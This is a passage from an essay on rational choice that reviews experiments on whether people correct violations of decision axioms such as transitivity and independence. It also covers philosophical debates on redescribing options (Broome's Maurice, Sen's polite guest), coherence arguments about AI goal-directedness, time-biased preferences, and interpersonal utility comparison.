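Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so Savage thought they should not affect either choice. Without them, both choices are between 100 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. Savage preferred the certain 100 million, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error". Independence would also have allowed him to keep D and switch from A to B, so he had to rely on his own taste to decide which choice was the error.

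Allais thought that a very prudent person could reasonably choose A and D. Mongin argues, against the usual interpretation, that Allais was making a claim about what a rational person may choose, rather than about what people do. He takes Allais's phrase "experimental definition of rationality" to mean finding people whom we have independent reason to consider rational and seeing whether they follow the axiom.

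Nora's friend could try something similar. If Nora's cycle comes from a shortcut, showing it to her might lead her to reject it.

### Explaining the axiom

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices designed to make them break several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), early work of this kind suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But the samples were small, and the experimenters often guided people towards changing their answers.

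Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a more even-handed test in 1974, using a version of Allais's problem. People who had broken independence read Savage's argument for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Both groups then chose again. Breaking independence remained the most common pattern, though only 29 people took part and the money was imaginary.

A replication with 147 students in Germany, who chose for real money, had a similar result. At first, 60 of them broke independence. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of these to obey it, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violations rose from 60 to 61. Among the students who had started with Savage's pattern of choices, 16 gave it up, as he had, and 17 kept it.

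If the experimenters had presented only Savage's argument, they might have concluded that explaining the independence axiom persuades people to accept it. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments switched as often as people who read only one, so the students weren't just obeying whoever spoke to them. But they could evidently see the appeal of both sides.

### Accepting a rule in advance

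Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people whether they accepted an axiom before showing them that they had broken it. The participants were 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The experiment covered transitivity, independence, IIA and three other rules:

- **Dominance:** choose a gamble if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount.
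- **Branch independence:** if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome in both doesn't change which one you choose. Savage's original choices break this rule.
- **Consistency:** make the same choice whenever the same two options come up.

Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let the experimenters apply it for them or to choose for themselves. Suppose a participant accepted transitivity and the experimenters selected that decision for payment. If she then chose A over B and B over C, they would give her A rather than C without asking. Since she could always choose for herself at no cost, she had little reason to accept a rule unless she expected to agree with it.

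People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each axiom. Reversed transitivity, for example, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose C over A. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 per cent.

They then made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier studies because people often break the axioms in them. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. So if Nora tells her friend that she believes in transitivity, that is little reason to expect her choices to be transitive.

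In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The experimenters told them there were no right answers, and the revised decisions could also be selected for payment.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
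| IIA | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the axiom.

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not stick to it once she understood the axiom and what it implies for her choices. They conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes, because people in the study changed their choices more than three times as often as they gave up the axiom. With the reversed rules, people gave up the rule in 35 per cent of conflicts and changed their choices to fit it in only 20 per cent.

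The overall figure of 47 per cent doesn't show the large differences between the axioms. Conflicts over dominance make up 41 per cent of the total, partly because people broke that axiom so often. There were 41 conflicts over transitivity, and people changed their choices to fit the axiom in about 27 of them.

### Axiom by axiom

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and could reproduce all the main figures. But they object that the original test treats every conflict as separate evidence, although many came from the same people. It also gives more weight to axioms that more of the questions tested. They instead calculate, for each person and each rule, the share of violations that the person corrected by changing a choice:

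correction rate = (violations before − violations after) ÷ violations before

Someone who broke IIA twice and corrected one violation has a rate of one half. For each axiom, Bayle and colleagues compare the average rate with the average for the reversed rule. If people only wanted to follow whatever rule they had accepted, the two averages should be about the same.

The averages differ reliably for only two of the six axioms, IIA and transitivity. For IIA, the 35 people who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 71 per cent of their violations on average. The 13 people who had accepted and broken the reversed rule corrected 17 per cent. For dominance, independence, branch independence and consistency, the differences could be due to chance. (Branch independence also passes if one applies Nielsen and Rehbeck's own statistical method to each axiom separately.)

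Nielsen and Rehbeck had already found something similar for independence. They repeated that part of their experiment online with 500 people, and 75 per cent accepted independence while 25 per cent accepted its reverse. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31 per cent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its reverse.

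Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment in March 2025 with 451 Americans recruited online. They tested only IIA and registered their plan in advance. They found the main result again, but it was much weaker than in the laboratory. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of IIA and 7 per cent of their violations of the reversed rule, so most violations of IIA went uncorrected even among people who had accepted it. Fifty-one per cent of participants accepted the reversed rule, which requires someone who picks vanilla from three flavours to reject it when one of the others runs out. It is hard to believe that half of them wanted this, so many probably misunderstood the rule or weren't paying attention.

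They did not retest transitivity. So few people accept and then break the reversed version that they would have had little to compare it with. The evidence that people side with transitivity more than with an arbitrary rule therefore still comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's 110 participants. Their test was also easy, because in two of the three sets of gambles that could produce a cycle, one gamble had a clearly higher average payoff and a smaller downside than the others. Bayle and colleagues suspect that most violations there came from inattention, which people readily correct. A cycle like Nora's, in which each city has some advantage, may be harder to give up.

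The results for the other four axioms are easy to overinterpret. The very few people who accepted reversed consistency produced only seven conflicts, so the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. People changed their choices to fit consistency in 79 per cent of conflicts, the highest rate for any axiom.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. But people gave up independence in only 16 per cent of the laboratory conflicts and left 47 per cent unresolved. An unresolved conflict is poor evidence of rejection, because participants also left about half of the dominance conflicts unresolved, and few of them can have wanted a worse chance of winning money. Their other explanation is more convincing. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of gambles, and people may not see how their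 choices break such rules even after an explanation.

### Gambles with a reason to break the rule

Critics of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment argue that it made the axioms look too good. Next to a set of absurd rules, any sensible rule is attractive, and nothing in the experiment suggested why someone might want to break one. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore left out the reversed rules and used gambles that give people a reason to violate the axioms. These three can produce a cycle:

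| Gamble | 40% of the time | 30% of the time | 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

One random draw determines which column pays, so a person who chooses one gamble can see what another would have paid. Someone who hates regret may choose Y over X, to avoid getting €5 when he could have had €14. He may also choose Z over Y, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 21 of 100 people made these three choices.

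Herweg and colleagues tested transitivity, dominance, branch independence and a version of consistency on 237 students in Bonn. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. At the end, everyone reviewed all their choices, including those that fitted the axioms, and decided again whether to accept each axiom. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and accepted the axiom in the end, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and finally declined it.

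About 70 per cent of the violations that could be classified as either intentional or mistaken were intentional. Of the 41 students classified for transitivity, 30 had violated it intentionally and 11 by mistake. Another 112 students saw the gambles in the plainer format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, and the share of intentional violations of transitivity was higher, at 83 per cent.

The two experiments conflict less than these figures suggest, because the figures cover different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to participants who had accepted the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restrict their data in the same way, fewer than half of the classifiable violations of transitivity are intentional. People who accept transitivity in advance are more likely to regard a violation as a mistake, so Nora's friend should ask whether Nora accepts transitivity before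 using it to correct her.

"Intentional" may also be too strong a word. In about 90 per cent of cases, students ended with the same decision about an axiom that they started with, and some may just have wanted to finish. Accepting transitivity meant letting the experimenters apply it to gambles the student hadn't seen, so even a student who had thought carefully might decline it because she expected it to sometimes give the wrong answer. She would be rejecting it as a rule without exceptions, but she might still find it a good guide to most of her preferences.

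### Reconsidering a retirement plan

An experimenter can also show people a conflict without mentioning a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investments for retirement, and presented the same decisions in different forms. One question might show an investment as a two-stage gamble, while another showed only the overall chance of each final income.

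When a student's answers to two such questions disagreed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change either answer, both or neither. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, students made their answers agree in 46 per cent of the conflicts. They changed answers that already agreed less than 2 per cent of the time, so they weren't just treating the question as a hint to change something.

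For cycles, the researchers instead told students that they couldn't work out how to rank certain investments from the answers so far, and invited them to number the investments from best to worst or to decline. Students gave a ranking 73 per cent of the time. Of the sets of choices that could contain a cycle, 38 per cent did at the start and 5 per cent did by the end of the second session.

The method favours transitivity, so this result supports it less strongly than it seems to. Any list numbered from best to worst is transitive, so a student could keep a cycle only by refusing to make a list. Most students who refused said they didn't know what they preferred. Some who agreed may not have known either, and may have made up an order because someone asked for one.

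The students' later answers suggest that many had not discovered a lasting ranking. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second, though the amounts of money had changed for most students.

Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether reconsidering made students' choices more consistent between two sessions. Initial choices matched 68 per cent of the time, and reconsidered choices matched 72 per cent. Among students who faced the same amounts in both sessions, agreement rose from 73 to 78 per cent. This is some evidence that students were moving towards preferences they really had, but the improvement is small.

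### Why do people change their answers?

Someone who changes an answer after seeing a conflict may have realised what she wanted all along. She may also have understood the question better, wanted to seem consistent, or deferred to the experimenter.

Deference probably explains some of the changes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, when people's choices conflicted with a deliberately bad rule, they changed the choices to fit it a fifth of the time, although these people had already accepted the rule. In the online experiment, participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to give it up, while those who did better were equally likely to do either. If people sided with independence because they understood it, we would expect the better reasoners to favour it more.

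But deference doesn't explain everything. Benjamin and colleagues found that students kept breaking one axiom, which requires that a safe investment someone has already turned down should not affect her later choices. Students broke it about 14 per cent of the time at the start of the first session and just as often at the end of the second. If they had been trying to please the researchers, they would presumably have corrected these violations too.

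A wish to seem consistent can't be the whole explanation either. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could have become just as consistent by giving up the axiom, but they usually changed their choices instead, at least for the real axioms. They must have had some reason to prefer the axiom, even if it was only that they cared little about the choices.

One online participant gave a reason of this kind, saying that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make. The participant switched all of them to what the rule required, and seems to have used the axiom to decide where they were still unsure.

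When the students at Cornell changed an answer to remove a conflict, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake when they first chose, and 38 per cent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second explanation as a sign that the students had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, it means that the students' preferences had changed, so the first answer may have been correct when they gave it.

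Even so, showing Nora her cycle is better than correcting it for her. Savage decided for himself which of his two choices to give up, and so did the participants in these experiments. If Nora says that she misread the question about Amsterdam, her friend learns which answer was the mistake, which can't be inferred from transitivity alone. If she keeps all three answers, her friend has a reason not to overrule her, though Nora may just be tired of the subject.

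### Gambles and moral convictions

All of these experiments compared an axiom with people's choices between gambles for modest prizes or imaginary incomes. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conflicts, participants chose between a 20 per cent chance of $10 and a 40 per cent chance of $6. Few people care much which of these they get, so they give up little by siding with the axiom. The participants had also accepted the axioms only as rules for choosing between gambles that paid up to $30.

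Philosophers who use transitivity to revise moral views ask people to give up much more than a choice between gambles. Most of Temkin's audiences would rather have an extra mosquito bite every month than two years of torture, and they are surely more attached to that judgement than to a gamble for $10. None of these experimenters asked people to accept transitivity, showed them that it conflicted with such a conviction, and let them give up either one. People who correct a careless choice between gambles might still keep the conviction and reject transitivity.

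## Can the axioms be applied without judging which options count as the same?

Transitivity has consequences only when the same option appears in more than one comparison. Nora's preferences for Cardiff over Bangkok and for Bangkok over Amsterdam form a chain only if "Bangkok" means the same thing both times. An example of John Broome's shows that it isn't always obvious whether two options are the same, and that the answer can determine whether a person's preferences form a cycle.

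Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. Turning them down for Rome doesn't trouble him in the same way, because he considers going to Rome cultured.

These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice could say that he has been comparing four options, not three. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is pleasant, while staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly. If these are different options, he has an ordinary ranking:

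1. Home, when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative is mountaineering

### Redescribing every cycle away

But anyone can use this defence. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, but likes it when Renault is. These preferences go in a circle, but if Fiat with Renault on offer and Fiat with Volkswagen on offer count as different options, Herb's ranking is as orderly as Maurice's.

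The same method works for any choices. Suppose Nora compares every pair of ten cities, and her friend describes each option as a city together with the alternative it was compared with. There are now 90 options, two for each of the 45 pairs, and each appears in only one comparison, so Nora's answers can't form a cycle. The friend can rank the 45 options she chose above the 45 she rejected and get a transitive ranking. Every possible pattern of answers is transitive under this description, compared with only about one in ten million when the options are just the cities.

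She would also lose her inferences, because "Bangkok instead of Cardiff" and "Bangkok instead of Amsterdam" would be different options, and Nora's first two preferences would imply nothing about her preference between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Any choices Nora made would satisfy transitivity, so it could not be used to predict them.

### What is it rational to care about?

Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) that redescription must have a limit. His principle is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, that could be such a difference, and Maurice's preferences would not form a cycle. Otherwise, "home" is a single option and his preferences do form a cycle. Mamou writes in *Rational Preferences and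 Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) that Broome doesn't commit himself on whether Maurice is rational.

Broome also gives a version that allows any redescription but sometimes requires indifference. Herb may distinguish two kinds of Fiat, but if the difference gives him no reason to prefer either, he must be indifferent between them. His ranking puts one kind first and the other last, so transitivity implies that he prefers the first. This violates the requirement, so both versions rule out the same preferences.

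Broome argues against a view that philosophers trace to David Hume, who held that someone who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger need not be reasoning badly. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational by itself, but that a person's preferences must fit together. Broome thinks this position is unstable, because the Humean can stop transitivity from becoming empty only by saying that Herb can't rationally prefer one kind of Fiat to the other. That would make a single preference irrational by itself, which the Humean denies is possible.

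An observer who applies the axiom has a similar problem. On Broome's account, she can't say whether anyone has broken transitivity until she has made substantive judgements, such as that cowardice is worth avoiding or that it doesn't matter which shares were next to Fiat on the list. These judgements aren't always easy to make. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. If feeling silly justifies treating home as two options, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred of Fiat when it is next to the wrong shares doesn't justify his distinction too. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him.

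A defender of formal axioms might compare them to logic, and the comparison holds up to a point, because transitivity itself doesn't rank anything. "Banks lend money, and the river has a bank, so part of the river lends money" is a bad argument because "bank" changes its meaning, but nobody concludes that logic isn't formal. The difference is that, on Broome's account, we can't tell whether an option has changed without deciding what is worth caring about, while checking whether a word has changed its meaning requires no such judgment.

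### The polite guest

Erna takes an apple when there is also an orange but leaves the last piece of fruit in the bowl. Her case is a version of an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Another of his examples, as Mamou retells it, produces a full cycle of choices. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and her host takes whichever is left. She picks a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one.

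The guest likes big apples best but doesn't want to leave her host with the worse of two apples. An observer who took the apparent inconsistency for a mistake might reverse one of her three choices and wrongly conclude, say, that she likes small apples more than oranges. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, answers yes to the title's question.

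An observer who thinks it absurd to be so polite about fruit can still understand the guest's choices by seeing that she cares about being polite. So perhaps the observer only needs to know what a person values, not whether the person is right to value it.

### What does the person care about?

Several philosophers have tried to use a person's own concerns to limit how options can be redescribed. Philip Pettit, whose view Mamou discusses, thinks that people want options because of their properties. If John goes to the cinema tonight, he will see a film, which he wants to do. He will also disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him, and he doesn't want that. On this view, staying home counts as two different options for Maurice if it is cowardly in one case but not in the other and he cares about that.

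This account can easily become circular. If the observer learns what Maurice cares about only from his choices, the cycle is evidence that home is worth more to him in one comparison than in the other. Any other cycle would provide the same kind of evidence about some option, so no cycle would count as a violation. Pettit would use our ordinary understanding of people to identify the properties that matter to them. Mamou finds this unconvincing, but it at least brings in evidence from outside the cycle.

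James Dreier proposes a more specific test. If Maurice's four-part ranking is real, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to going mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because whenever mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. This is awkward if preferences are just dispositions to choose. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives a definition common in economics, that someone prefers A to B if she would choose A given the choice between them. Dreier thinks Maurice can still imagine the comparison and say what he prefers. If Maurice hasn't noticed the cycle, or doesn't care what he turned down, Dreier considers his preferences irrational.

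Real events can provide evidence too. Suppose Maurice chooses mountaineering over staying at home, and bad weather then cancels the trip. If he is relieved, he probably does prefer staying home to mountaineering, as long as he hasn't had to turn the trip down.

Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail Dreier's test. Mauricette has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She prefers mountaineering to home whatever the alternative, so she doesn't have the preference that Dreier's test requires. The observer can deal with her case by splitting Rome, rather than home, into two options. Her ranking is then Rome when she could have gone mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome when she could have stayed at home. But to know which option to split, the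 observer must already know what bothers Mauricette or ask her about every possible split.

Filipović objects that Herb would pass the test, since he could say that he prefers Fiat beside Renault to Volkswagen. But if Herb wants only a high return, he has no reason to distinguish Fiat offered beside Renault from Fiat offered beside Volkswagen, unless he wrongly believes that Fiat's returns depend on what else was on offer. If he hates owning Fiat after turning down Volkswagen, he cares about something besides money, and his preferences are strange but not clearly inconsistent. So the test can exclude some cycles, but anyone with strange enough concerns can pass it. Filipović is right that this makes transitivity a weak requirement.

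Mamou's own solution divides the work between two theories. Savage wanted the description of a decision to include everything relevant, and Mamou argues that decision theory assumes it does. Maurice can't claim that both the three-option and the four-option descriptions are complete. He is irrational if the three-option description is complete but not if the four-option one is, and a separate theory has to determine which is complete. Filipović doubts that this helps, because a separate theory based on the person's interests will exclude very little, and one that departs from them needs a standard from somewhere else.

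The same assumption lies behind an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer the gamble. These people are inconsistent only if "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome to them. This is fairly safe to assume, because most of them would presumably agree if someone pointed it out, whereas Maurice would not agree that his two ways of staying at home are the same.

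### Can a better theory avoid the problem?

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory gives the same results however finely one divides the options. In his theory, the value of staying at home is an average over the ways it could turn out:

V(home) = P(cowardly) × V(home and cowardly) + P(not cowardly) × V(home and not cowardly)

Suppose Maurice gives home without cowardice a value of 10, Rome 7, mountaineering 5, and home with cowardice 2. An observer who thinks the two ways of staying at home are equally likely would give home a value of 6. She would then predict that he chooses Rome over home and home over mountaineering, and she would be wrong both times. To predict his choices correctly, she must know that the probability of cowardice is 0 when the alternative is Rome and 1 when it is mountaineering. She must also know that Maurice cares whether staying at home is cowardly. If he didn't, both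 ways of staying at home would have the same value, and distinguishing them would make no difference. Jeffrey's theory therefore makes redescription harmless, but the observer still has to find out which differences matter to Maurice.

Filipović proposes not distinguishing options by what the person turned down, so home is the same option whatever else was available. A gift of $100 can still differ from $100 of stolen money, because someone can end up with either regardless of the alternatives. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, including Maurice's, which seem reasonable. Filipović accepts this and gives up the claim that rationality always requires transitivity. Anyone who adopted the proposal but kept the universal requirement would be making a substantive judgement that cowardice or politeness of this kind can never rationally affect a ranking.

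Money pumps don't solve the problem either, because they also depend on how one describes the options. Maurice would pay £20 to swap a mountaineering trip for Rome, and another £20 to swap Rome for staying at home. If someone then offers him the mountains again, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third £20 to go. He has lost £60, although his ranking of the four options, which counts carefree and cowardly stays at home separately, is transitive. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, since the last offer takes away the carefree stay at home that he had paid for. Filipović replies that the other trader used no secret knowledge. If a transitive ranking doesn't protect Maurice from trades like these, the risk of such losses can't explain why transitivity is required.

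### Utility over complete histories

An observer can describe an option in even more detail, by including everything that has happened before it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used complete histories of this kind to argue that an advanced AI system could satisfy the coherence axioms without pursuing anything we would recognise as a goal. Take a robot that only twitches, and define

u(history, action) = 1 if the robot would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

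Over any fixed number of steps, the robot's behaviour gets a higher total than any other behaviour would, so the robot maximises a utility function. Nora also maximises one when she pays the travel agent £60 for the ticket she started with, if the function gives her a point for each swap. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

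AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives an example of why histories can matter. Airline passengers pay for flights and end up back at home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped them, but they don't mind because they wanted the trip.

One reply to Shah is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on how it came about. Nora then ends up with the same ticket and £60 less, so if she values money at all, she has done worse than if she had refused every swap. But this limit also excludes Maurice's cowardice, the guest's manners, and the difference between keeping a promise and breaking it with the same result. A looser limit would let utility depend on the past only in regular ways, such as how long someone spends in each state. It would exclude the function we invented for the robot, but also promises. The axioms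 don't determine which limit is right, and anyone who chooses one is judging what a person could sensibly care about.

AI Impacts instead replies that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function to fit it. Coherence depends on what the agent wants and believes. If Nora wants a holiday and her money, and pays £60 for nothing, she has failed by her own standards, even if someone who loved swapping tickets would have been delighted. This is a good reply, but an observer can use it only if they already know something about what Nora wants. The function that fits everything can't replace that knowledge, because we could write it down only once we knew what the robot would do, so it predicts nothing new.

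### Weighing an axiom against a judgement

Huemer's case for trusting formal principles compares their reliability with that of substantive judgements, as if we could assess the two separately. But transitivity conflicts with Maurice's preferences only if home is a single option. Suppose an observer is 99 per cent sure that transitivity is sound and 80 per cent sure that home is one option. She can be at most 80 per cent sure that Maurice must give up one of his three preferences, and becoming more certain of transitivity won't raise that limit.

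Huemer's original principle about pairs of wrong acts failed for a similar reason in the case of Sam's bomb. Cutting only the red wire is a morally different act from cutting both the red and blue wires, and we can see this only by thinking about what happens to Sam and the bystanders.

Sometimes it is much clearer that an option stays the same than that the disputed judgements are right. Someone could remove the cycle from Rachels's chain of pleasures by claiming that two years of pleasure are a different option when the alternative is one year than when it is four. Few people would believe this, since the person enjoying the pleasure might never know what the alternative was. In this case the axiom gives us a reason to doubt the other judgements.

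Nora's friend can also avoid Broome's question of what it is rational to care about, because she only wants to know what Nora cares about. Suppose Nora explains that she would feel unadventurous if she turned down Amsterdam for Cardiff, but not if she turned down Bangkok, because the flight is very long. Her ranking is then Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam and, last, Cardiff when she could have gone to Amsterdam. If she chose from all three cities herself, she would pick Bangkok, because picking Cardiff would mean turning down Amsterdam. But on a surprise trip she doesn't turn anything down, so her friend should book Cardiff.

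## What do the choices of a fully coherent person leave open?

Suppose Nora's preferences satisfy every axiom, she never makes a mistake, and redescription is no longer a worry. By watching enough of her choices, her friend could work out how she ranks any cities or lotteries, but very different people could have made the same choices.

### Strange preferences

In Hume's example, a man would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger. Suppose he assigns a utility of 1 to ordinary life, 0.5 to the destruction of the world and 0 to a scratched finger. If he maximises expected utility, he satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, even though he would choose the certain destruction of the world over a 51 per cent chance of a scratch and a 49 per cent chance of ordinary life.

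Hume thought reason could not condemn such a preference, because a desire isn't a copy of anything and so can't be true or false. He allowed that a desire could be called unreasonable only if it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve what they want. Even then, he blamed the mistaken judgement rather than the desire.

The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed. In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* quoted in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), he imagines a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. The man would rather face great suffering on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the suffering as much as anyone would.

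His preferences are orderly at any one moment but change at midnight. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) gives a cleaner example. Garfield especially hates pain on Mondays, though it feels no worse then, and would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. Suppose he gives Monday pain ten times the weight of pain on other days. If the operation causes 8 units of pain without anaesthetic and 1 unit with it, he values the Tuesday operation at −8 and the Monday operation at −10. His preferences never change and contain no cycles.

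Parfit complains that such people draw an arbitrary line. Podgorski turns this into a principle that a rational person's preferences don't respond to differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. The principle allows people to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla because they enjoy the taste more, but Garfield has no such reason. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan considers the principle an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski rightly objects that someone can prefer apples to oranges for no reason without being inconsistent, as they would be if their preferences among fruit formed a cycle. So if Garfield is irrational, it is for a substantive reason rather than because of inconsistency.

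A follower of Hume can reply that nobody has reasons for their most basic preferences, so Garfield is in the same position as everyone else. It is also hard to find a principle that condemns him without condemning ordinary people. For example, a rule that how much you care about a pain should depend only on how it feels would also condemn parents for caring more about a pain because it is their child's.

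In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) shows how far this difficulty extends with Proximus, who often chooses a much worse pain later over a mild pain soon. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and has no regrets. The obvious objection is that a delay doesn't make a pain hurt any less. Parfit calls this an excellent argument, but a purely self-interested person can't use it, because a pain doesn't hurt any less when someone else feels it.

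Most people also can't claim that the timing of pain never matters to them. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, which he has forgotten, or will have one hour of it later today. He would hope that he had already had the ten hours, and he thinks most people would too.

These comparisons make it harder to explain what is wrong with Garfield, but they don't make his preference look more sensible. His choices show what he wants, but to know what would be good for him, an observer needs a further premise that no axiom provides, such as that pain is equally bad on every day of the week.

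Sometimes a strange preference has an ordinary explanation. Sharon Street imagines a man, Indy, whose mind changes every Tuesday so that he feels detached from pain. He schedules his operations for Tuesdays because he doesn't really suffer then. Someone who suffered on Tuesdays but didn't care about it in advance would schedule operations the same way.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) suggests a choice that would distinguish them. Each man chooses between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. A machine ensures that the Tuesday suffering feels as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. Someone who only wants to suffer less will choose the real Wednesday, while someone who doesn't care about suffering on future Tuesdays will choose the Tuesday.

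### Comparing two people

Knowing what Nora prefers doesn't tell her friend how much Nora cares compared with anyone else. Choices between cities fix only the order of her utilities, and choices between lotteries still leave the end points of the scale open. If a function u represents Nora's preferences over lotteries, then so does

v = a × u + b

for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does if she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Every such scale agrees that the step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok is three times as big as the step from Bangkok up to Cardiff. But the choice of a is arbitrary, so the size of a step means nothing until the friend has something to compare it with.

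This matters if Nora goes on holiday with Tom. On a scale from 0 to 1, Nora gives Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, while Tom gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 0.5 and Cardiff 0. The friend wants to book the city with the highest total:

| Scale | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Tom's numbers multiplied by 10 | 10 | 5.75 | 1 |
| Nora's numbers multiplied by 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

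Each row fits everything that Nora and Tom would choose separately, yet each makes a different city the winner.

Putting both people on a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between the best and worst city matters equally to them. That is wrong if Tom would happily go anywhere and Nora has dreamed of Cardiff for years. The friend could ask how much each would pay to get their favourite, but then she has to assume that a pound matters equally to both. She could also go by how excited or disappointed they seem, if she assumes that people who seem to feel similarly really do. Each of these assumptions can be reasonable, and she needs at least one to add up the numbers.

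Even for Nora alone, utility may not measure how much she would enjoy each city. She said that a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. She might expect her enjoyment of Bangkok to be three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Or she might expect it to be only halfway up, and dislike taking chances. Both explanations predict the same choices between lotteries. To tell them apart, the friend could ask Nora whether the step up in enjoyment from Amsterdam to Bangkok seems bigger than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, and assume that her answer measures something real.

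### Betting on the rain

Those lotteries had known probabilities. When the probabilities aren't given, an observer has to infer both beliefs and values from the same choices, and can mistake one for the other.

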